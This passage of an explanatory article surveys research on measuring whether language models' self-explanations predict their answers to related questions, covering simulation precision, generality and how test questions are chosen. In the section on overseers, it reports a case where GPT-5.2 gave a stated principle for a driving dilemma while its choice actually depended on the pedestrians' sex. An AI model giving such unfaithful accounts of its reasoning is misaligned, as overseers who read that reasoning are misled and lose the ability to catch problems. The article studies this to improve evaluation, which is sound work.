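# Measuring whether a language model's explanations are consistent across related questions, and what consistency says about faithfulness

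## Consistency, plausibility and faithfulness of explanations

Explanation consistency is the degree to which the reasons a language model gives for an answer fit its answers to related questions. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) give an example of inconsistency in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*. A model answers "yes" to "Can sparrows fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?", since penguins are birds, but it answers "no".

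The conflict is between the explanation of the first answer, that all birds can fly, and the answer to the second question, that penguins cannot. The two answers are both true, so they do not conflict with each other or with the facts. The explanation is also consistent with the answer it came with, since sparrows can fly if all birds can. A model that said "yes" to both questions would therefore be consistent, but wrong about penguins. Changing the penguin answer would remove the conflict. So would a narrower explanation of the sparrow answer, for example that sparrows have light bodies and wings strong enough to lift them, which gives a reader no reason to expect penguins to fly.

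Checking explanations for factual errors would catch the false claim that "all birds can fly", but it would not catch every inconsistency. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper with the same first author, gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork, and bacon is pork. The explanation is coherent and its background facts are correct. A reader who trusted it would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find in Casablanca, but when asked whether it is, GPT-4 answered "no".

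The explained model is the language model whose answers and explanations are under evaluation. A related question is one whose answer a reader should be able to infer from the model's explanation of its answer to a first question. Many papers call these "follow-up" or "counterfactual" questions. The simulator is a person, or a second language model standing in for one, that reads the explanation and predicts the explained model's answers to the related questions.

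### Self-explanations, before and after the answer

The reasons in these examples are self-explanations, which are explanations in ordinary language that a model gives for its own answers. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, use the term to distinguish them from earlier explanations, which came from a separate model or algorithm that sometimes had almost no connection to the model it was supposed to describe. In a self-explanation, the same weights (the numbers that training sets) generate both the answer and the explanation, so the explanation could in principle draw on whatever produced the answer.

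Researchers disagree about whether a language model has knowledge of how it produces its answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model has no access to its own prediction process when it writes an explanation, and that genuine introspection is therefore unlikely. Madsen and colleagues raise the possibility that a model that imitates human behaviour well enough, in both answering and explaining, might produce matching answers and explanations without any knowledge of itself.

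Self-explanations take several forms. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) illustrates these with a film review that calls a movie boring but visually ok. If a model labels the review negative, its explanation might be a claim that "boring" was the word that mattered most, a claim that the label would have been positive with "great" in place of "boring", or reasoning written out in sentences, as in the bird and sandwich examples.

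A model can write an explanation in sentences before or after its answer. For a post-hoc explanation, the model answers first and then writes reasons, given the question and its own answer. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model first writes intermediate steps and then produces an answer that depends on the question and those steps. In the sparrow exchange, the post-hoc form is "Yes. All birds can fly," and the chain of thought is "Sparrows are birds, and all birds can fly, so the answer is yes."

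The order matters because an explanation can influence the answer only if it comes first, and even then the model may not rely on it. This is why Chen and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that chain-of-thought explanations would reveal more of the decision process and allow better predictions. Both forms can fail as the sparrow explanation does, and researchers score both.

### Three properties of an explanation

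Consistency here means agreement between an explanation and the explained model's answers to related questions. The consistency score is the share of related questions that the explained model answers as the simulator predicts, counting only questions whose answers the simulator can predict from the explanation. The 2023 paper calls this score "simulation precision".

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output.

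An explanation can be consistent, plausible or faithful without being either of the other two. Suppose a test lists two options under every question, and the explained model answers "yes" to the sparrow question only because "yes" is listed first. Here are three explanations it might give.

| Explanation of the sparrow answer | What happens on related questions | Property present |
|---|---|---|
| "Sparrows are light and have strong wings." | "Can swallows fly?", with "no" listed first. The reader predicts "yes"; the model answers "no". | Plausibility only |
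| "All birds can fly." | Questions about penguins, ostriches and kiwis, with "yes" listed first each time. The reader predicts "yes"; the model answers "yes". | Consistency only |
| "I took the option that stood first." | "Can penguins fly?", with "yes" listed first. The reader predicts "yes"; the model answers "no", because here a memorised fact outweighs the order of the options. | Faithfulness only |

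The explanation in the second row is unconvincing to anyone who knows about penguins, and it is unrelated to why the model said "yes". It still predicts the answers, because the layout of the test happens to bias them all in the same direction. The explanation in the third row accurately describes how the model reached one answer, but it is a poor reason for a claim about birds. It also fails to predict the next answer, which the model reaches in a different way.

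Plausibility is the easiest of the three to measure, since researchers can ask people to rate explanations or can compare a model's explanation with one that a person wrote. However, Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that ratings depend on who gives them. A medical explanation full of technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson even though a doctor would spot its flawed reasoning. Comparison with a single human explanation is also limited, because people often explain the same decision differently. For example, two annotators may both label a message as hate speech but give different reasons.

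Faithfulness is much harder to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating it, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. When people rate an explanation as good, they are measuring plausibility. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* likewise attributes the difficulty to the lack of ground-truth explanations, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on evaluating explanations, treats the lack of a directly observable gold standard as the fundamental challenge.

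The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness matters in practice. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to reflect how the model reasoned. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and will depart from the model's real reasoning for some inputs, which means that someone looking for a counterexample will almost always find one. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given set of similar inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended purpose.

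A perfectly faithful explanation may still be useless to a reader. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* gives the example of a model's raw weights, which describe its computation completely but which no person could use to predict its answers.

Researchers disagree about how prediction relates to faithfulness, and even papers by the same first author differ. The 2023 paper treats simulatability (how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations) as a special case of faithfulness, while the 2025 paper lists consistency, plausibility and faithfulness as three "orthogonal" metrics. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, go further than the 2023 paper and build a faithfulness metric out of prediction, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The definitions above don't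 settle whether a high consistency score is evidence of faithfulness; that requires experiment and argument.

### Three things that "consistency" can mean

Papers on explanations use "consistency" for at least three kinds of comparison. The sparrow case is a comparison between an explanation and the model's answers to related questions. The reasons the model gives for those later answers don't matter, so only its "no" about penguins counts.

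Explanations can also be compared across different questions. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) call two explanations inconsistent if they offer contradictory arguments. In their example, a model is asked two questions about one image. When asked whether there is an animal in the image, it answers "yes" and explains that there is a dog. When asked whether it can see a husky, it answers "no" and explains that there is no dog.

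The contradiction shows that at least one thing has gone wrong, but not what. One of the explanations may be unfaithful. Alternatively, as Camburu and colleagues note, both may be faithful, because the model may have recognised the dog when it processed the image with the first question but missed it with the second. The explanations would then accurately reflect a fault in the model's perception.

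This comparison can give a different result from the one in the sparrow case. Suppose the model answers "yes" about penguins and adds that not every bird can fly, but penguins can. The reader of "all birds can fly" predicted that answer, so the consistency score counts it as a success, even though the two explanations contradict each other.

The remaining comparison needs no second question, because it checks whether an explanation fits the single answer it explains. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, propose a method for this called CC-SHAP. It estimates how much each input token (a word or piece of a word) contributed to the answer by hiding randomly chosen parts of the input and recording how the model's prediction changes. It then estimates how much each input token contributed to the explanation, and compares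 the two patterns. If "sparrows" contributed most to the answer but another part of the prompt contributed most to the explanation, the explanation fits the answer poorly.

Parcalabescu and Frank use "self-consistency" as a broad label that also covers older tests, in which researchers edit the input and check whether the answer changes. One such test, devised by Madsen and colleagues, closely resembles the sparrow case. A model rejects a candidate for a senior software job, and the researchers ask it for the smallest edit to the résumé that would turn the "no" into a "yes". The model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. The researchers then give the edited résumé to the same model in a fresh session and see whether it now answers "yes". The explanation provides both the related question and the predicted answer, so the test needs no simulator. However, it works only for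 explanations that specify an edit or name particular words. "All birds can fly" does neither, so someone has to work out what it implies.

### Where the idea of testing by prediction came from

The idea is older than self-explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, criticized researchers for mostly judging whether a system was understandable by a "you'll know it when you see it" standard, and suggested experiments to use instead. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, altered the second task by showing people an edited input and asking them to predict the output,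 because this scales better than asking people to invent edits. They also measured how well people predicted before seeing any explanations, to isolate what the explanations added. Their explanations came from algorithms and included, for instance, lists of the features that weighed most in a classifier's decision. The 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues applied the altered task to free-text explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still uses the same basic setup, in which a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a new question, first without the explanation and then with it.

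Users want explanations that pass such a test because nobody can try a model on every input. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a semi-autonomous car, whose engineers cannot list every scenario in which it might fail. If an explanation shows how the system decides, people can judge whether its method is sound in cases they have not tried. Unlike the sandwich explanation, which misleads its reader, such an explanation also gives ordinary users a correct mental model, meaning a working idea of what the system will do and where it is likely to go wrong.

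Overseers have a similar need with higher stakes, since some AI safety proposals rely on people or other models reading a system's stated reasoning to catch problems. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, a driving dilemma in which continuing straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. An overseer who read only the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that the pedestrians' sex mattered.

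The usual way to try to train away such failures is finetuning, which means further training an already trained model on a smaller, purpose-made set of examples. In a method they call explanation-consistency finetuning, Chen, Singh and colleagues finetune a model on synthetic answers, such as "all birds can fly so penguins can fly", written to agree with earlier explanations. To see whether the model has learned a general habit or only the training material, they also score it on datasets that the finetuning did not use. Researchers call such a dataset out-of-distribution when its topics or required skills differ from those of the training data.

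## How the consistency score is computed

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen and colleagues, released in 2023 and published in revised form in 2024) introduced the procedure that later studies build on. In earlier work on written explanations, people predicted the model's answer to the same question that the explanation was about. Chen and colleagues instead tested each explanation on other questions. They did so because an explanation may give away the answer to its own question, as "all birds can fly, so sparrows can fly" does, and because reading a new explanation for every input is tedious for users.

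The procedure has five steps:

1. The explained model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model reads the explanation and writes several related questions, aiming for ones whose answers a reader could infer.
3. The simulator reads the original question, the answer and the explanation. For each related question, it either predicts the explained model's answer or declares the answer unpredictable.
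4. The explained model answers each related question separately, without seeing its earlier explanation.
5. The researchers set aside the unpredictable questions and count how many of the others the model answered as the simulator predicted.

Readers can disagree about whether an explanation lets them predict a model's answer to a new question. In one example, a model says that a monkey would not outlive a human, because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some annotators thought they could predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" from this, because the explanation shows that the model compares average lifespans. Others disagreed, because it gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore defined the task as logical entailment. A related question is predictable only if the original question, answer and explanation together imply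 an answer to it.

Simulators may use common knowledge to fill gaps in an explanation. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will answer "yes" to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", because pigs are omnivores. But simulators must follow the explanation's claims, even false ones. In one of the paper's examples, a model claims that an elephant weighs about one pound, so the simulator should predict that the model will say an elephant can't defeat a tiger.

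Under this rule, the researchers can record a mismatch even when the model's answer doesn't contradict its explanation. For example, a model that wrongly classed pigs as herbivores could consistently answer "no" about chopsticks. Chen and colleagues accepted this because checking the model's background knowledge for every related question would be slow and difficult.

### The formula for precision

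The consistency score, or simulation precision, is the expected match between prediction and answer over the predictable questions. For a finite set of questions, that is a simple average:

$$\text{precision} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \in C^*}\big[\mathbf{1}[h_{e_x}(x') = o_{x'}]\big] = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*}\mathbf{1}[h_{e_x}(x') = o_{x'}]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the original question, $o_x$ is the explained model's answer to it, and $e_x$ is the explanation.
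- $C$ is the set of related questions, and $x'$ is any one of them.
- $h_{e_x}(x')$ is the simulator's prediction for $x'$. It takes the value $\bot$ if the simulator cannot predict an answer. The prediction also depends on $x$ and $o_x$, which the notation leaves out for brevity.
- $C^*$ is the set of predictable questions, meaning those in $C$ for which $h_{e_x}(x')$ is not $\bot$, and $|C^*|$ is how many there are.
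- $o_{x'}$ is the answer that the explained model actually gives to $x'$.
- $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, here the average over $C^*$.

Suppose the explained model outputs "Sparrows can fly because all birds can fly," and a generator writes ten related questions. Eight are about whether eagles, swallows, pigeons, owls, parrots, gulls, penguins and ostriches can fly. The other two are "Can bats fly?" and "Do robins migrate?" The simulator predicts "yes" for the eight birds and marks the other two questions unpredictable, because the claim that all birds can fly implies nothing about bats or migration. The explained model then answers "yes" for the first six birds and "no" for penguins and ostriches. Six of the eight predictions match the model's answers, so precision is 6/8, or 75%.

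If the researchers had counted the two unpredictable questions as failures, the score would have been 60%. Leaving them out makes sense, because an explanation that implies nothing about bats can't mislead anyone about them. But the score can then be based on far fewer questions than the generator wrote. On one of the two datasets in the study, simulators could predict answers to only 58.7% of the related questions.

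A single explanation can score anywhere from 0 to 100%, which some papers write as 0 to 1. In their later finetuning paper, Chen and colleagues give an example that scored 0. A model was asked whether a television series would get a fourth season, and it explained that the series had run for three seasons and that shows typically end after three. A reader could apply that rule to many other shows, but none of the model's answers to the predictable questions matched what the explanation implied.

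### Generality, and how a weak explanation can score well

Precision alone does not show how much an explanation lets a reader predict. Chen and colleagues therefore pair it with generality, which measures how varied the predictable questions are:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{\substack{x',x'' \in C^* \\ x' \neq x''}}\alpha(x',x'')$$

Here $x'$ and $x''$ are two different predictable questions, and $\alpha(x',x'')$ is their similarity. The sum runs over every ordered pair, and the fraction in front turns it into an average. Generality is one minus this average, so it is defined only when there are at least two predictable questions.

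The paper uses three similarity measures. BLEU, which researchers devised to score machine translations, measures how much the two questions' word sequences overlap. Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of the questions from a separate model. Jaccard similarity is the number of words the questions share divided by the number of different words in the two combined, ignoring common words such as "can".

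Without the word "can", the bird questions "Can eagles fly?" and "Can owls fly?" contain three different words, "eagles", "owls" and "fly", and share one, "fly". Their Jaccard similarity is therefore 1/3. Every other pair among the eight questions has the same similarity, so generality is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

"All sparrows can fly" is narrower than "all birds can fly", so its predictable questions might be about eight kinds of sparrow, such as house sparrows and tree sparrows. "Sparrows have what it takes to fly" is vaguer. Because it leaves out what flying takes, a reader can predict almost nothing about other birds, and perhaps the only predictable questions are "Do sparrows fly?" and "Are sparrows able to fly?" If the model answers "yes" to all the predictable questions for each explanation, the scores are as follows.

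| Explanation | Predictable questions | Matches | Precision | Generality (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All birds can fly." | 8 | 6 | 75% | 0.67 |
| "All sparrows can fly." | 8 | 8 | 100% | 0.50 |
| "Sparrows have what it takes to fly." | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.33 |

The vague explanation gets a perfect precision score but contains almost no information. The narrow one is more useful and, unlike "all birds can fly", it is true. A lower generality score is therefore not always a defect, but readers can use it to judge how wide a range of questions the precision score covers.

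The generality score depends heavily on the similarity measure. For the same StrategyQA questions, Chen and colleagues report a generality of 72.9 out of 100 with BLEU, 66.2 with Jaccard similarity and 29.6 with cosine similarity. A generality score is therefore meaningful only when compared with others that use the same measure.

Chen and colleagues compared several explanations of the same input and found no trade-off between precision and generality. The rank correlations were between −0.007 and 0.048, depending on the dataset and the similarity measure. These models hadn't been trained to maximise precision, and models that have been might still show a trade-off. The finetuning paper checked a simpler way of gaming the score, writing shorter or longer explanations, and found no correlation between length and consistency on any of seven datasets.

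### What the 2023 study found

Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models surpassed both long ago, so the results are best read as a historical baseline.

One of the two tasks was StrategyQA, a dataset of yes/no questions that require several facts. To answer "Would a pear sink in water?", for example, a model has to compare a pear's density with water's. The researchers used ten related questions per explanation, and people acted as the simulators.

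The other task was reward modelling, or judging which of two responses people would prefer. Developers use these judgements to train other models, so a bias in the judgements can spread to those models. Each item in the dataset, Stanford Human Preference (SHP), is a post with two candidate responses, and a related question is a new post with two new responses. In one example, a model prefers a reply about adding blueberries to a pound cake because it gives more specific instructions. The related question is about printing a design on a T-shirt, and the simulator predicts that the model will again choose the reply with specific instructions. The researchers used six related questions per explanation, with GPT-4 as the simulator.

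They tested both chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations. The precision scores, in per cent, were:

| Model and type of explanation | StrategyQA | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 77.3 | 86.3 |
| GPT-3.5, post-hoc | 76.8 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 81.1 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4, post-hoc | 83.9 | 91.5 |

Both tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%. All eight figures are well above that, but Chen and colleagues still call a precision of about 80% low for a two-way choice. On StrategyQA, a reader who trusted the explanation would have been wrong about the model's answer to roughly one predictable question in five.

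Random guessing is also an easy baseline to beat. In the T-shirt example, one reply gives detailed instructions and the other suggests looking for videos on YouTube. Most readers would expect a model to choose the detailed reply without knowing its views on cake. The study did not measure how well simulators predict without the explanation, so its precision figures show how often predictions came true but not how much the explanations contributed. Hong and Roth (2026) set out to fill this gap in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*

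The researchers also took StrategyQA questions that the model had answered correctly and made it write an explanation for the wrong answer. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the procedure can distinguish good explanations from very bad ones. The lower figure is below 50%, presumably because an explanation of a wrong answer leads the simulator to expect further mistakes that the model doesn't make.

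In the second, people wrote explanations for their own StrategyQA answers and then answered related questions. Their precision was 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4 on the same examples. Either people are not perfectly consistent or the procedure misses some of their consistency, so 91.5% is a more realistic target than 100%. GPT-4 falls about 9 points short of that target.

GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's by 5.5 points on StrategyQA and 6.5 on SHP. Chen and colleagues caution that the two models may differ in many ways besides size, so the gap is not evidence that scale alone improves explanations.

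It made little difference whether the model gave its explanation before its answer (chain of thought) or after it (post hoc), though the researchers had conjectured that chain of thought would do better. Averaged over the two models, post-hoc explanations were about 1 point ahead on StrategyQA, and chain-of-thought explanations were about 1 point ahead on SHP. (These results follow the paper's table of scores; they are reversed in its text.) Hong and Roth also found no clear advantage for chain of thought when they returned to StrategyQA in 2026.

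Precision also did not rise with accuracy. The models were more accurate on StrategyQA than on SHP (75.9% against 66.7%), but their explanations were less precise (79.8% against 89.0%). Chen and colleagues conjecture that precision depends more on the complexity of the decision process than on the model's accuracy. On SHP, a model can apply a simple rule to many posts, such as preferring the more specific reply, whereas each StrategyQA question requires different facts.

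### Precision and plausibility

Chen and colleagues also asked whether more plausible explanations are more precise. Each input had four explanations, one from each combination of model and explanation order. People rated how plausible each explanation was, and the researchers correlated those ratings with precision. The correlation averaged 0.012 across inputs, or 0.021 when computed on ranks.

The raters' plausibility ratings correlated with each other at +0.388, far more strongly than with precision, so disagreement among raters does not by itself explain the weaker correlation with precision. Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to produce explanations people like may not make those explanations more predictive. This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that rewards outputs people prefer.

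The precision scores are also noisy, which weakens the evidence that there is no correlation at all. Each explanation has ten related questions, and on StrategyQA 58.7% of them are predictable, so a typical score is based on about six questions and one changed answer moves it by about 17 points. That much noise would hide a modest correlation. The 2023 version of the paper claimed that the result was not due to noise in either measure, but the 2024 version claims this only for the plausibility ratings. The result is still evidence against a strong correlation, and so against using human approval as a substitute for the consistency score.

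Newer studies that compare predictions with and without an explanation have had mixed results. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from every model they tested helped with prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two Qwen models did not help simulators, and suggests that the difference may be due to the tasks.

### Extending the score to free text

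The precision formula checks whether a prediction equals an answer. This works for yes-or-no answers but not for summaries or advice, because nobody can predict their exact wording. An explanation can still narrow the possibilities. If a model's explanation is that a summary should include the key event, a reader can expect its summary of an article on the opening of the 2024 Paris Olympics to mention the opening ceremony.

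Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore have the simulator predict a set of possible outputs instead of a single one:

$$\text{precision} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}[M(x') \in h_{e_x}(x')]\big]$$

Here $x'$ is a related input, such as a new article, and $p$ is the distribution of predictable inputs. $M(x')$ is the explained model's actual output, and $h_{e_x}(x')$ is now the set of outputs that the simulator considers possible. A prediction succeeds if the actual output is in this set. An input is predictable if the explanation makes the set much smaller than the set of all possible outputs. The formula for generality stays the same.

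No one can list every summary that would fit an explanation, so the method estimates precision from the explanation's parts. GPT-4 Turbo splits the explanation into separate points. For instance, one explanation of how to summarize news yields four points: a person's key decision, the factors behind its success, its major outcomes, and overall statistics. A new article counts as predictable only if it contains all four. Precision is the share of the four that appear in the tested model's summary of that article.

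This estimate is more lenient than the definition. If the summary leaves out the statistics, it falls outside the predicted set, so it scores 0 under the definition but 3/4 under the estimate. These figures therefore can't be compared with yes/no precision, and the 50% chance level does not apply to them.

Limpijankit and colleagues tested the method on summaries of news articles and on medical suggestions in reply to patients' questions. In the evaluation with human annotators, the model being explained was GPT-4 Turbo. The ranges below cover chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations.

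| | News summaries | Medical suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.81–0.89 | 0.51–0.59 |
| Generality (cosine) | 0.49–0.52 | 0.20–0.26 |
| Related inputs that were predictable | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Explanations split into points correctly | 96% | 57% |

The method worked for news summaries but largely failed for medical suggestions. A larger automated evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 showed the same pattern, with precision of 0.66–0.93 for news and 0.46–0.66 for medicine.

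The researchers attribute the low medical scores to the models' behaviour. As a check, they showed the model its original explanation while it wrote the new outputs, and precision rose to 1.00. Outputs that follow the explanation can therefore get full marks. However, GPT-4 Turbo had split 13 of the 30 medical explanations incorrectly, in one case listing a possible cause, heat-induced asthma, as a symptom. Some of the medical scores were therefore computed from the wrong points, and the researchers call the method less suited to this task.

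Medical advice is also harder to predict because adding a detail to a question can rightly change the answer, even when everything in the original question still holds. A patient who sometimes has chest pain during exercise might be told to warm up and train less hard. If the patient adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, sensible advice would be to stop taking it. A model that gives the right advice both times can still get a low precision score.

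Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the score suits tasks that depend on a skill, such as picking out what matters in an article, better than tasks that depend on stored knowledge. Their experiment can't fully separate the type of task from the style of explanation. The news prompts required the models to describe their approach in abstract terms and leave out all details of the article, while the medical prompts required the particulars of the patient's case, so the prompts partly caused the gap in generality. They may also have partly caused the gap in precision, since almost any competent news summary mentions the key event.

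## How the related questions are chosen

The consistency score is an average over a set of questions, so it depends on which questions are in the set. In the sparrow example, the model scored 75% because two of the eight predictable questions were about flightless birds. If the generator (the language model that writes the questions) had written questions only about flying birds such as eagles and gulls, the same model with the same explanation would have scored 100%. With questions only about penguins and ostriches, it would have scored 0%.

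Chen and colleagues list this dependence among the limitations of their 2023 paper. Their score should in principle cover every predictable question that someone could put in ordinary language, but it covers only those that a language model happens to write, which probably leave out some kinds of question altogether. They recommend that the people who build or use a model decide which questions matter to them. For example, questions about penguins matter for a zoo's information desk but not for a quiz about garden birds.

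Researchers have obtained related questions in five main ways. The examples below all start from "Can sparrows fly?" and the explanation "All birds can fly."

| Source of the related question | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the original question | "Are sparrows able to fly?" | A reader can predict the answer without the explanation. |
| Language model that reads the explanation | "Can penguins fly?" | Two models with different explanations get different questions. |
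| Controlled edit of the original question | "Can most sparrows fly?" | The explanation may have no bearing on the part that changed. |
| Real case from an existing dataset | "Can swallows fly?", from the same quiz | The dataset may contain few cases that the explanation covers. |
| Adversarial search | Any question that gets the model to claim that not all birds can fly | The search finds failures but can't show how common they are. |

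Mayne and colleagues take related inputs from real cases in datasets, such as one on heart disease, instead of writing synthetic edits. The choice of inputs may affect a study's conclusion, since a different mix of tasks could explain why their result conflicts with that of *Would this change your answer?*.

### Paraphrases and questions written from the explanation

Paraphrases are the simplest related questions to produce. In the finetuning paper, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 write exact paraphrases of the original questions in addition to related ones. Paraphrases test whether the model's answers are stable, which can't be assumed, since the model they studied gave the expected answer to only about 74% of paraphrases before finetuning. But a reader who knows the model's answer to "Can sparrows fly?" can predict its answer to "Are sparrows able to fly?" without the explanation, so a good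 score on paraphrases is weak evidence about the explanation.

Chen and colleagues tested how reading the explanation affects the questions a model generates by comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with Polyjuice, a program that rewords or alters the original question and ignores the explanation. Reading the explanation did little to make the questions more predictable. On StrategyQA, simulators could predict answers to 55.9% of the Polyjuice questions, 52.7% of the GPT-3.5 questions and 56.1% of the GPT-4 questions. But the questions written from the explanation were more varied. Generality, measured with Jaccard similarity, was 33.6 out of 100 for Polyjuice, 61.0 for GPT-3.5 and 58.9 for GPT-4.

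This is probably because a lightly edited question stays on the original subject, where the explanation often still applies. An explanation about birds will usually cover a reworded question about sparrows, but such questions reveal little about how the model answers questions about other birds. Mixing the questions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 raised generality further, apparently because each model produced questions that the other did not, so the researchers used the mixture for their main results.

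### How far the score moves when the setup changes

Even when a language model writes the questions from the explanation, researchers have to choose the model and the prompt. In an appendix to the finetuning paper, Chen and colleagues report a stability check in which they computed the consistency score under 14 settings. They varied four things:

- **Explanation format.** The explanation either listed only facts or also spelled out the reasoning, and it either included the answer or left it out.
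- **Question generator.** GPT-4 wrote the questions in 13 settings and GPT-3 in one.
- **Decoding.** The generator either wrote 20 questions in one list or produced them one at a time by random sampling.
- **Prompt.** The prompt either stopped at the end of the instructions or went on to supply the first words of the generator's reply.

The scores ranged from 82.9% to 88.8%, each with an error of 2 or 3 points, and the researchers concluded that the metric is stable.

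The 5.9-point range is wider than some of the gains that the score is used to detect. On each of the seven datasets not used in finetuning, the consistency score on related questions rose by 2.7 to 4.5 points. Researchers who scored a model under one setting before finetuning and another afterwards could see a change that large even if the finetuning had no effect. A fair comparison uses the same setting for both models, as this one did, so anything that shifts both scores equally cancels out.

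Chance could account for the whole range of the 14 scores, since their standard deviation is about 1.6 points, less than the reported error on any one of them. This supports the claim that no setting has a large effect, but the check is too imprecise to rule out effects of a few points. For example, the score fell from 87.7% to 83.2% when only the generator changed, from GPT-4 to GPT-3, and rose from 84.8% to 88.8% in another pair of settings when only the end of the prompt changed. Either difference could be real or due to chance.

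In all 14 settings, a language model writes questions for a reader to answer from an explanation, so the check doesn't show what would happen if researchers switched to controlled edits or real cases.

### Questions that depend on a further fact

The generator's prompt in the finetuning paper contains worked examples. In one, the original question is "Could a bee hummingbird balance a scale with a single pea on it?" The explanation gives the bird's weight as about 2 grams and the pea's as about 1 gram. The related question is "Could a pea balance a scale with a dollar bill on it?" The expected answer is "yes", because a dollar bill also weighs about 1 gram.

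The explanation doesn't give the weight of a dollar bill. If the model answered as though a bill weighs a tenth of a gram, it would say "no", which fits its claim about peas, but the score would record a mismatch. Conversely, if the model answered as though a pea and a bill each weigh 5 grams, it would say "yes" and be scored as consistent, although it had contradicted its own figure for the pea. In both cases the question tests the model's knowledge of dollar bills at least as much as its stated reason.

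Another worked example in the same prompt avoids the problem. In its explanation, a ballet lasts 45 minutes and a heart operation takes 3 to 6 hours. The related question is whether someone could watch the ballet twice before the operation ends. The reader has to double 45 minutes but needs no new fact, so a "no" would contradict the explanation. The consistency score gives this question and the dollar-bill question equal weight.

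Researchers can't drop every question that needs a further fact, because even the penguin question depends on the fact that penguins are birds. Any capable model can identify a penguin as a bird, but its estimate of a banknote's weight is much less certain. Researchers could ask the model separately how much a dollar bill weighs, and set the related question aside if the simulator assumed a different weight. In 2023, Chen and colleagues considered this kind of check too slow and difficult.

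### When two models get different questions

If the generator works from each model's own explanation, two models tested in the same setting can get different questions because their explanations differ.

The television example from the finetuning paper illustrates the difficulty. Before finetuning, the model explained that shows typically end after three seasons, and this explanation scored 0. After finetuning, it explained that the network had renewed the series, *The Flash*, for a seventh season, and the score was 0.74. The new explanation supports predictions about only one series, so the generator presumably wrote a much narrower set of questions. The new explanation is better for readers because it drops the misleading rule. But the higher score does not show that the model would now do any better on the questions it failed before.

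In the 2023 study, some of GPT-4's 5.5-point lead over GPT-3.5 on StrategyQA could also come from easier questions.

Pooling the questions from both models and asking each model all of them would still leave the two scores covering different questions, because the score counts only predictable questions, and which ones are predictable depends on the explanation. From a pool of 20, a broad explanation might let a reader predict 16 answers and a narrow one only 4. Researchers could limit the comparison to questions that are predictable from both explanations, but they would then lose the cases where the broad explanation goes beyond the narrow one. They could also count every unpredictable question as a failure, which makes the sets equal but penalizes a narrow explanation for what it doesn't cover. None of these options is neutral, but reporting generality next to the score at least shows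 when a model is more consistent because its explanations cover less.

### Controlled edits

Questions made by editing the original question avoid part of this problem, because they don't depend on the explanation and every model can get the same ones. Researchers can also choose exactly what changes. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, for instance, the model answers questions about a passage, and the related input keeps the passage but replaces the question.

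Hong and Roth, in a study released in January 2026, compared edited questions with model-written ones on StrategyQA. They based their edits on pragmatics, the study of how context and shared expectations affect what people mean. In particular, they drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, according to which speakers should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. They made four kinds of edit:

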